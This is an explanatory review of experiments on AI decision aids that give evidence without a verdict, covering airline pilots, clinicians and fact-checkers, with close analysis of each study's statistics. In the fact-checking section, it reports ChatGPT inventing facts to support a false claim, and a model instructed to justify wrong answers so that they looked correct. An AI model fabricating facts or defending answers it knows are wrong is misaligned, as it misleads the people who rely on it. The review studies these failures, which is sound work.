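Zhang and colleagues counted the mistake in the first row as over-reliance. Pilots with recommendations made this mistake significantly more often than pilots with only the table (*p* = 0.02). The increases for the other two groups were not significant.

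These counts don't show that continuous support reduced over-reliance compared with recommendations, though Zhang and Reicherts (2025) later describe the result that way in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*. With eight pilots per group, a gap at least as large as six versus four would appear by chance about 30% of the time. The two designs differ even less in the second row, where three pilots with continuous support and two with recommendations avoided Hanover because of traffic. The clearest result is that pilots did best on this problem with a plain table that contained no evaluations.

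The highlights help to explain why removing the recommendation wasn't enough. Berlin, the most popular alternative to Hanover, had a slightly wet runway, which the system marked in red. Pilots with only the table either ignored the wet runway or briefly noted that it didn't matter. Many pilots who saw the red mark agreed that the runway was safe but still found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot with continuous support said the mark led them to consider Hanover. The display marked a minor problem at Berlin and left out a major one at Hanover, so it steered pilots without naming an airport, which made it quasi-suggestive in Silver's terms.

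### Decision times and combining the two designs

Continuous support did not take longer than recommendations, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to because pilots would have to reach their own conclusion. After the engine failure, pilots decided an average of 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with only the table, 99 seconds faster with continuous support and 119 seconds faster with both. The differences between the three AI versions were not significant. The versions also did not differ significantly after the airport closure, when pilots were under no time pressure.

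The combination did best in the medical emergency, the most urgent of the three. Pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone. Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. Some had picked Casablanca during normal flight in case they needed to land quickly. Pilots with recommendations alone saw the same suggestion but had prepared less, so they spent more time checking it.

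This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the time saving is weak. The difference had a *p*-value of 0.07, which Zhang and colleagues counted as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They also started timing only when pilots opened the system or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots with continuous support had already been able to study the table for a couple of minutes, so some of their thinking took place before timing began. Doing that thinking early helps in an emergency, when time matters more, but it doesn't mean the decision took less work overall.

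Early access also makes it hard to tell what effect withholding the recommendation had. Pilots with continuous support saw no recommendation, but they also saw the table and highlights earlier than pilots in the recommendation group. An experiment could separate these effects by showing one group the highlights without recommendations only after the emergency began, and showing another group recommendations throughout the flight.

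Preparation helped less when circumstances changed. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine before choosing an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before the airport closure, they had mostly prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, but they needed a convenient airport near Hamburg. In both cases, pilots with the combined version tended to rely on the recommendations instead.

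The pilots disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or suggested adding them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of them accepted the highlights, although seven stressed that a highlight must make sense to be useful. The pilots agreed much more about the table, which 30 of the 32 valued for putting so much information in one place. When they asked about the system, they mostly wanted to know what it had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Answering that could expose a gap such as the missing traffic data, but explaining how the formula weighted its criteria would not.

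Each pilot in the experiment worked alone, whereas airliners normally have two. A second pilot might have thought of the traffic at Hanover. The experiment also lacked several real cockpit tools. It still usefully complements studies of students or online workers, because its participants were experts who knew of considerations that the aid did not take into account. People with that knowledge lose more if a recommendation stops them from using it.

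### Effects on later decisions

A recommendation can also affect later decisions. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI recommended the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told players that the moment was critical. Players also played some games without help.

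Recommended moves improved the immediate decision most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, because they had to continue from a position they hadn't worked out for themselves. Alerts that didn't recommend a move improved the immediate decision less but led to stronger play afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none.

Most of the experiments on AI explanations scored each case separately, so they could not have detected an effect of one decision on later ones. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance of a good move by ten percentage points and an alert raises it by seven. The recommendation is worse overall if, compared with the alert, it lowers the chances of good later moves by more than three points in total. A pilot could face a similar problem after accepting a diversion airport without learning why the others were worse, if the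 weather there deteriorates and the plan has to change.

For experts, alerts provided over 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, while less experienced players benefited less. An alert is useful because it shows the player that the position needs special care. Since the AI's advice was highly accurate, the experiment doesn't show how either kind of help would work if the AI often flagged the wrong moments or recommended bad moves.

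### Newer forms of continuous support

Continuous support is an example of what Zhang and colleagues call process-oriented support, which helps with the hardest part of a decision instead of producing the final answer. They regard evaluative AI as another example, suited to decisions where the hard part is comparing possible explanations, whereas the hard part of a diversion is gathering information. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) applies the same idea to displays for trauma teams.

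Language models can support a decision by responding to the user's own reasoning. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One AI recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then gave feedback on what they might have missed. People using the second AI built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades. But participants found the recommendations more useful for new ideas and easier to act on, and their preferences between the two AIs were evenly split. Unlike the pilots' table, the second AI also makes people write out their reasoning before they get any help.

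An aid can also influence when people stop looking for information. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) compared two kinds of feedback given during a search. Feedback on the general meaning of the evidence encouraged people to stop when they felt they knew enough, while feedback on its exact details encouraged more thorough checking when the evidence was well structured. Neither effect is always desirable, because a pilot low on fuel must stop searching sooner than an investor with a week to decide.

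An aid could also remove only the worst options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues developed an aid for series of decisions that limits which actions the person can choose from. They report that people and the aid together can do better than either could alone. Some of the pilots had suggested something similar, with the system hiding very bad airports or marking the suitable ones. This would give pilots less to read without recommending a single airport, but if the system wrongly ruled out the best airport, a pilot might never consider it.

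## Clinicians: trauma treatment and spinal X-rays

Like the pilots in the diversion experiment, doctors often have information about a case that an aid lacks, so an aid that supplies evidence and leaves the decision to the doctor seems well suited to them. In an experiment on trauma care, doctors did significantly better with information and a recommendation than with no aid, but information alone brought no significant improvement. However, the difference between the two aids was not significant. In studies that showed doctors similar past cases, gains ranged from none to large, partly because some sets of cases nearly revealed the diagnosis.

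### Two displays for a trauma team

When a badly injured child reaches hospital, the trauma team has to decide quickly whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni and colleagues designed two displays for these decisions and tested them online.

Both displays updated as information arrived, showing the child's vital signs and injuries, counting the abnormal findings and marking changes in colour. One display did only this, so it was information-only automation. The other also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation on each of the two treatments once all the information was in.

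Thirty-five clinicians from six health systems took part, with 20 working in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each worked through 12 simulated cases, adapted from real ones that were hard to predict with a statistical model. An audio recording, 91 seconds long on average, gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. The clinicians could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the recording ended.

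Each clinician had no aid for three cases, the information display for three, and the display with recommendations for six. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated the AI so that nine of the 12 recommendations shown to each clinician were right and three were wrong. They told the clinicians that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. After they excluded one clinician who had technical problems, 816 decisions remained.

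| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no aid | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendation against no aid | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendation against information alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) | 0.15 |

The odds of a correct decision are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Unaided clinicians were right about 56% of the time, so their odds were 56 to 44, or 1.27. An odds ratio of 1.26 raises those odds to 1.60, or a 62% chance of being right, and an odds ratio of 1.80 raises them to 2.29, or 70%. These percentages are only illustrations, because the odds ratios also adjust for the type of decision and the clinician's specialty.

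The confidence interval in the first row is wide. It runs from about 50% to about 72%, against a baseline of 56%, so information alone could have been mildly harmful or very helpful. Only the third row compares the two aids directly, and its interval includes both no difference and a large advantage for the recommendation. The experiment therefore shows neither that information alone improves decisions nor that it is worse than information with a recommendation, though the estimates favour the recommendation, as they did in the vehicle task.

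### Recommendations that came late

In 134 of the 408 decisions assigned to the display with recommendations, the clinician answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. These clinicians had in effect used the information display, but the analysis counts these decisions under the display with recommendations.

The recommendations that clinicians did see rarely changed their answers. After seeing one, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in only 16 decisions. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and still gave a wrong answer in 69, usually by keeping one they had already chosen. They saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave the wrong answer in 34, an over-reliance rate of 48% by the usual definition. But in 26 of those 34 decisions they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so following bad advice can explain at most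 eight of the errors.

The timing also casts some doubt on the significant result. The two displays were identical until the recording ended, so a recommendation couldn't have improved the final answers that clinicians chose during it. Yet 64% of those answers were right in the recommendation condition, compared with 55% in the information condition. Part of the gap exists because the 64% excludes clinicians who later corrected a wrong answer, but those 16 corrections can account for only about three of the nine points. Clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected their answers to be checked against a recommendation, but chance is a simpler explanation. Either way, the odds ratio of 1.80 probably overstates what the recommendations contributed.

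Neither display changed how long clinicians took to reach a first or final answer. This is reassuring for a setting where delays can be fatal, though everyone had to follow the pace of the recording. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that timing recommendations would be a dilemma in a real system. An early recommendation could stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but it would be based on less information and would be wrong more often.

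### Divided views

Eighteen of the clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Some of those who ignored the advice thought it lacked nuance, or distrusted it because they didn't know how the developers had trained the system. Several worried that overruling the advice could damage colleagues' trust in them or count against them in court, and one surgical resident thought junior doctors would find it hardest to disagree.

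As a group, the clinicians preferred the display with recommendations to having no aid, but their rankings of the two displays did not differ significantly. In an earlier survey of 19 physicians at the hospital where the researchers designed the displays, 17 wanted recommendations and only three wanted to know how well the model performed.

The clinicians had fewer worries about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues see a risk in this, because a display can also mislead by stressing a minor finding or leaving out an important one. The red mark on Berlin's wet runway misled some of the pilots in this way. The researchers suggest that a display should show which findings the team has not yet collected.

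### Similar X-rays in place of a diagnosis

Doctors often learn from past cases, so an aid could show them cases like the current one and let them draw the conclusion. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested this with 16 orthopaedic doctors: ten spine specialists and six residents, who are still in training.

Each doctor looked at 18 X-rays of the spine, said whether there was a fracture, and rated their confidence. The system then found three similar X-rays with known diagnoses. Two had the diagnosis the doctor had just given and one had the opposite. The doctor then gave a final answer. The system never offered its own diagnosis, so it was an evidence-only aid. It also used a form of cognitive forcing, because the doctors had to answer first.

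Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% (*p* = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, making 11 corrections and five new errors. The published test treats the before and after answers as if they came from separate groups. Comparing each diagnosis with the same doctor's earlier one gives a *p*-value of about 0.21, which is still not significant. Cabitza and colleagues estimate that confirming an effect this small would take about 6,000 decisions.

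No group received a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether seeing similar cases is better or worse than seeing a suggested diagnosis. There was also no group that looked at the X-rays a second time without help, so some of the corrections might have come from the second look alone.

Another problem is that the aid always showed two cases that supported the doctor's first answer and one that contradicted it. A doctor who had missed a fracture, for example, saw two X-rays without fractures and one with. This may help explain why so few doctors changed their minds, and why their confidence, when it changed, rose about twice as often as it fell. Showing one case of each kind, or two that contradicted the doctor, would have been a stronger test of the idea.

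Similar cases can also mislead because two X-rays may look alike for reasons that have nothing to do with a fracture. The closest matches for one patient showed no fracture, although the patient had one that was hard to see on an ordinary X-ray, while the closest match for a patient without a fracture had one. Missing a fracture is worse than a false alarm because the patient may go untreated, whereas a further scan usually corrects a false alarm.

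### The argument for friction

Cabitza and colleagues designed the aid to be slightly inconvenient. They call this approach "frictional AI", a term for any decision aid that deliberately adds effort so that people keep thinking. Other examples are an aid that gives no answer in hard cases, two programs that present arguments for opposite diagnoses, and an aid that makes people wait. They also include Miller's evaluative AI.

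Like Schemmer and colleagues, they worry that an aid that gives complete answers will erode people's skills. They expect this to get worse as the aid improves, because a doctor has less reason to question an aid that is nearly always right. Doctors might also defer to the aid to protect themselves against accusations of malpractice. An aid that shows only similar cases avoids this because the doctor still has to read the X-ray.

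They acknowledge that the evidence for this worry is still weak, but argue that caution means treating it as true until someone shows otherwise. Withholding a diagnosis is risky too. If the diagnosis would have been right and the doctor misses the fracture, a patient is harmed now to prevent a loss of skill that may never happen. Caution alone can't settle which risk is greater, and their experiment doesn't help, because it didn't measure skill or what doctors would have done with a suggested diagnosis.

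### Comparing similar cases with a recommendation

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), a much larger study, made the comparison that the X-ray study lacked. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and 13 colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. Participants diagnosed each image as one of seven types of skin lesion, first without help and then with one of several kinds of support.

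The same neural network provided two kinds of support. One was its probability for each of the seven diagnoses, which amounts to a recommendation with some indication of doubt. This raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The other was a set of similar images with their known diagnoses, which didn't improve accuracy. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they opened fewer of the similar images as the study went on.

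The probabilities had an advantage only when they were mostly right. When Tschandl and colleagues altered them to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5 percentage points became a median loss of 6.3. They did not run a similar test with misleading similar images, so the study shows how much withholding a good recommendation reduces performance, but not how much withholding a bad one protects it.

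A smaller study of skin lesions, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023), found a large benefit from similar images. Nine dermatology readers each diagnosed 100 images. At least a day later, they diagnosed the same images again, with the six most similar images from a database shown alongside each one. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, and the number of harmless lesions they mistook for melanoma fell by 53%.

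But a coloured border around each of the six images showed its diagnosis, and about 81% of the retrieved images had the same diagnosis as the new lesion, averaged over the seven types. Readers could therefore have done well by picking the most common colour, without comparing any skin. In Silver's terms this is quasi-suggestive guidance, and the study may be better evidence of the value of a good recommendation than of the value of reasoning from cases. The readers had also seen every image before, though Gassner and colleagues rotated the images to make them harder to recognise.

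By contrast, the spinal X-ray aid and the pairs of hotel reviews in Lai and Tan's experiment always included cases with each possible answer, so the labels didn't reveal the system's prediction. Neither improved accuracy significantly. The skin study with 302 people fits this pattern less well, because its similar images didn't always cover each possible answer and still didn't help. Participants had to enlarge small pictures to examine them, and many stopped doing so.

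Searching for cases also takes time, and faster reading may not make up for it. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (2025) describes a test in which three radiologists read scans of lung disease. Their accuracy was 53.6% with a tool that found similar scans and 35.7% without it, a difference the paper describes only as a trend. With the tool, they spent 54 seconds reading each scan instead of 104, but 81 seconds looking things up instead of 31, so the total was 135 seconds either way.

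### Heatmaps without a verdict

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested a clinical version of an explanation-only aid. They asked 94 qualified and student radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, to look for injuries and other abnormalities in images of arms and hands. Participants gave a first answer, saw a heatmap marking the areas that had influenced an AI's hidden diagnosis, and answered again. They then saw the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it as a percentage.

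Average accuracy was 52.2% at first, 52.8% with the heatmap and 60.6% with the diagnosis. On images with an abnormality, the heatmap significantly lowered accuracy, from 65.9% to 57.6%, and the diagnosis then raised it to 72.4%. One possible reason is that a heatmap on the wrong part of a bone draws attention away from the fracture. The marked text in the toxic-comment experiment may have caused people to overlook things in a similar way.

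The improvement after the diagnosis is harder to interpret. Everyone saw the aids in the same order, and at the last step they judged a whole examination, with two or more images, instead of one image at a time. The extra views could have helped regardless of the AI's diagnosis. The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and many participants used a phone. Extra views are a less likely explanation for the harm from the heatmap, because participants judged single images both before and after seeing it.

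### Softer advice on sepsis

Other recent clinical experiments have kept the advice but made it less definite. The largest was on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five experts had rated every treatment in advance, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating.

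The AI found the 100 most similar past patients and compared death rates under each treatment. Doctors saw the treatment with the lowest death rate, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without the AI.

| | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
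| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Clinicians made significantly better choices when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid (*p* = 0.002). They also made better choices with the recommendation than with options to consider (*p* = 0.14) or no AI (*p* = 0.077), but these differences were not significant.

The most direct advice did best, which is surprising because the AI's preferred treatment was optimal less often than the doctors' own choices. The doctors seem to have used it as a starting point. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same amount of fluid with different drugs, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that doctors reassessed the patient because the recommendation conflicted with their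 plan, much as the emergency physician in the trauma study described. Only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder, but five of them had received the most direct advice.

Softer advice did not prevent over-reliance. Doctors who saw several options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor options. Opposing suggestions that seemed equally strong confused some doctors. When a warning covered a good treatment, doctors chose that treatment less often. This is a problem for the idea, raised by some of the pilots, that an aid could safely only rule out the worst options.

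The results come from six cases chosen because they were hard, and the model did better than doctors on an ordinary mix of patients. The results also don't show what effect evidence alone would have had, because even a list of treatments to avoid is advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a similar comparison in radiology, in which physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses were only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those who received no advice (confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0).

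*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same sepsis researchers, did include displays without explicit recommendations. In the study, 25 doctors training in intensive care thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. One display listed what was unusual about a patient, and another showed what clinicians had done for similar patients. The doctors used such information to resolve contradictions and consider alternatives. The study was too small to compare accuracy, with only five or six decisions per display for each case. The researchers also note that the most common treatment among similar patients could itself count as a recommendation.

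### Experts and novices

Evidence without a conclusion should suit experts better, since they know how to interpret it. The spinal X-ray study gives this some support. The published rates imply the following counts.

| | Residents (108 diagnoses) | Specialists (180 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing similar cases | 83% | 76% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 1 | 10 |
| New errors | 3 | 2 |

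The two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at about 81%. Six of the ten specialists improved overall, but no resident did. Yet the residents rated the similar cases significantly more useful than the specialists did. This is another reason not to judge an aid by how helpful people find it.

The specialists corrected ten errors and made two new ones, which would be fairly unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.04 by a rough test that doesn't account for differences between doctors). But the residents started out more accurate, so they had less room to improve, and they took about 15% longer on the task, perhaps because they were keener to prove themselves. Cabitza and colleagues also overstate the gain when they write that the aid prevented one mistake in every six diagnoses by specialists, which would be 30 mistakes, when the net reduction was eight.

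The heatmaps had an effect in the same direction. On X-rays with an abnormality, students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% when they saw the heatmap, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell only from 68.4% to 64.5%. After they then saw the diagnosis, the radiographers' accuracy rose to 84.8%, but the students' rose only to 59.9%, which was still below their initial accuracy. Students also changed their minds more often after both kinds of feedback.

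Novices gain far more from support that comes close to giving the answer. In the large skin study, the least experienced people benefited most from the AI's probabilities and changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing them, while experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained only when they were unsure of their first answer. Showing similar cases can also come close to giving the answer. In *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System for the Differentiation of Interstitial Lung Diseases* (2021), three novices identified 18%, 28% and 44% of lung diseases correctly without help, and 84%, 82% and 90% with a tool that found scans with similar patterns. The tool also included a textbook and let them narrow the possibilities using facts such as whether the patient smoked, so the similar scans may not explain all of the improvement.

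The amount of interpretation an aid leaves to the user therefore matters. A novice can copy a diagnosis or count coloured borders, but has to know something about fractures to see why one X-ray resembles another.

In *Can Less Be More?*, a small study at the University of Lübeck, De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025) tested this difference directly. They asked 11 physicians and 10 medical students to diagnose and treat forearm fractures in children. One aid recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons. The other, modelled on evaluative AI, responded to the user's own ideas and let the user compare several of them. Everyone used both aids, and each aid was sometimes wrong.

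The difference between the two aids did not vary significantly between students and physicians on any measure. De Vries and colleagues still conclude that students, unlike physicians, relied too much on the less automated aid, because the students seemed to do worse with it when it was wrong. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion (*p* = 0.21, with 21 people). The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of its results, since a note to the table assigns positive scores to one aid and the text implies that they belong to the other. The study therefore doesn't establish whether experts and novices need different designs.

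Novices may benefit more from an explanation if someone first turns it into a rule they can use. Tschandl and colleagues found that their network gave more weight to the skin around a lesion when predicting actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, than when predicting other diagnoses. Doctors tend to concentrate on the lesion itself and often miss this diagnosis. After the researchers taught medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, the students correctly diagnosed 47.3% of these lesions, up from 32.5%.

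## Checking factual claims with retrieved evidence

Almost anyone can use a passage that settles a factual claim, whereas similar X-rays help only people who know what to look for in them. An aid for checking facts can supply only such passages (an evidence-only aid), write an argument based on them, or state a verdict of true or false. People who see passages repeat fewer of the model's mistakes than people who see its verdict and explanation, but they also get fewer claims right when the model is right, and they take longer. Rough estimates from three experiments suggest that people judge more claims correctly with the verdict than with passages once the verdict is right about 70% to 75% of the time.

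### Passages or a verdict

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

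The study had five groups of 16 people. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant, averaging 188 words each. The third saw the claims with a short text by ChatGPT, which gave a verdict and explained it using the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and this text. The fifth saw two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

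People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. They spent 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the verdict and explanation. The verdict was right on 78% of the claims. The table sorts the claims by whether the verdict was right, even for the groups that didn't see it.

| Correct judgements | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
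|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People given a wrong verdict were less accurate than people given no help. The second and fourth rows provide the best test of withholding the verdict, because both groups had the passages. Adding the verdict and explanation raised accuracy by eight points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 11 when ChatGPT was wrong. With 16 people per group, both differences could be due to chance.

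The passages helped little with claims that ChatGPT got wrong, and people who had them were barely more accurate than chance on those claims. One reason is that the search sometimes missed a sentence needed to check the claim. ChatGPT was right on 80.4% of claims when the passages contained everything needed and on 67.6% when they did not, and people also did much worse when something was missing. As with the house-price charts, hiding the model's conclusion gives people limited protection from its errors when they have to rely on the same flawed material.

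These results come from an old model, the version of GPT-3.5 available in the summer of 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to catch. When people rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself, and a better model would probably contradict itself less often. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York.

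### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence when they also see a verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, the screen showed a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened with a click. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third got no explanation.

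The researchers chose the claims so that the model was right on half of them and fairly certain on half. People had to decide whether to use the model's prediction or do more research. Since everyone saw the verdict, the experiment doesn't test the effect of withholding it.

About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, few people followed links to outside sources, so putting the documents on the same screen probably helped. Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8% and the verdict in 41.1%.

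Explanations replaced some of this reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with either kind of explanation. The share of decisions in which people reported using the evidence hardly changed, from 68% without an explanation to 71% with an explanation of the verdict and 65% with an explanation of the certainty. Many people may have read the explanation, checked one document and stopped.

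The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the model's predictions. Overall, people used 73% of its correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. All three groups made good decisions 68% to 70% of the time, counting both using a correct prediction and declining a wrong one as good decisions. So the people who read less evidence did about as well as those who read more. But "do more research" was a safe option, and people who chose it may not have known whether the claim was true.

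### When a verdict matters

Warren and colleagues originally planned to ask people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. Three people tried this version while thinking aloud. They often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the model's prediction and explanation, because they could answer without them. The researchers then asked instead whether people would use the model's prediction, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Two more people tried the new version and paid more attention to the AI.

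Three people are very weak evidence, and talking to a researcher may have made them read more carefully than usual. The change of task still raises a doubt about experiments in this field. People have to think about the AI when researchers ask them whether to accept its answer, but they may not need that answer if researchers ask about the claim itself and the evidence is short and sufficient. Neither hiding nor showing the verdict would then do much harm.

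A verdict probably matters more when the evidence is long, incomplete or hard to interpret, or when time is short. These conditions also make it harder to notice a wrong verdict. In the 2023 experiment, people given both passages and a verdict had to find the relevant sentences in nearly 1,900 words. Most said they had relied on the passages, but their lower accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got wrong suggests that the verdict may still have influenced them.

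The user's task also affects what a designer can withhold. A journalist who wants to know whether a claim is true can work without a verdict, but someone checking an AI's output has to see the AI's answer, so the designer can withhold only a second opinion on it.

### Withholding a second opinion

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* with people who checked sentences from the chatbot Gemini. They built an AI checker from a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim in a sentence, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1%.

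People had an advantage over the checker only on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The checker was right on 60.5% of these. The researchers tested nine ways of presenting the checker's work against giving people no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each.

| Correct judgements on the 280 sentences | All | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
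| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure is an estimate from the other two in its row. Search results with quotes were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (*p* = 0.023). One such result among nine comparisons could be due to chance, and quotes alone were not significantly better than quotes with reasoning and verdicts. The results are more convincing for cases where the verdict was wrong. In those cases, people given quotes with reasoning and verdicts were significantly less accurate than people with no help (*p* < 0.001), whereas people given only quotes were not.

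Jain and colleagues then let the checker decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people who saw quotes. This combination was right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the checker alone. But the people who saw quotes could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of their advantage.

With practice, individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% on the full set by the third round, and the quotes no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences. Showing the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. For practised people, these results strengthen the case for withholding the verdict but weaken the case for showing the evidence.

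### How accurate the verdict has to be

In a third experiment, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (*To Believe or Not To Believe*, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The answers gave details such as where a study took place, and the researchers made about 30% of them wrong. One group had the whole article, another had its three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

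Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not significant. But the published averages imply that people with the explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers and caught only about 40% of the wrong ones, while people with the paragraphs accepted about 84% and caught about 81%.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes disputed an answer anyway. This put the explanations at a disadvantage in the comparison, because an ordinary checker would presumably defend fewer wrong answers.

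The break-even formula used for the house-price experiment roughly estimates how accurate a model must be before it helps to show people its conclusion. The calculations below are not from the three papers.

| Experiment | Gain from the model's conclusion when right | Loss when wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 7 points | 19 points | 74% |
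| Irons and colleagues | 14 points | 40 points | 74% |

The close agreement is partly luck, since the tasks differed and some groups were small. The estimates again assume that reliance doesn't change with the model's accuracy. Still, they help explain why withholding a verdict can look good in one setting and bad in another. DeepMind's checker was well above the break-even level on the full set of sentences but well below it on the sentences it was unsure about. This suggests showing the verdict when the model is confident and only the evidence when it is not, provided the confidence scores are reliable.

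### Arguments for both sides

A language model can also argue both for and against a claim, as evaluative AI would require. In the 2023 experiment, showing both arguments reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but lost much of the benefit of right ones. Overall accuracy works out at about 69% from the experiment's figures, no better than with the retrieved passages.

People most often decided by judging which argument was more convincing (41.8%). This could mislead them, because ChatGPT sometimes invented facts for the wrong side. For instance, it supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by ranking him third in all-time wins when he was fifth.

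In another 26.9% of cases, people noticed that both texts pointed to the same answer. For example, one claim referred to the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane*, but both texts acknowledged that there was more than one. ChatGPT had failed to make a case for the wrong side. A newer model might argue the wrong side more skilfully and remove this clue.

Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two sets of reasoning with opposite verdicts. This caused no significant over-reliance, but it also didn't help people when the checker was right. Accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below the 67.3% for people with no help. People shown both sets had at least twice as much to read as with any other kind of help, and may have ignored the reasoning.

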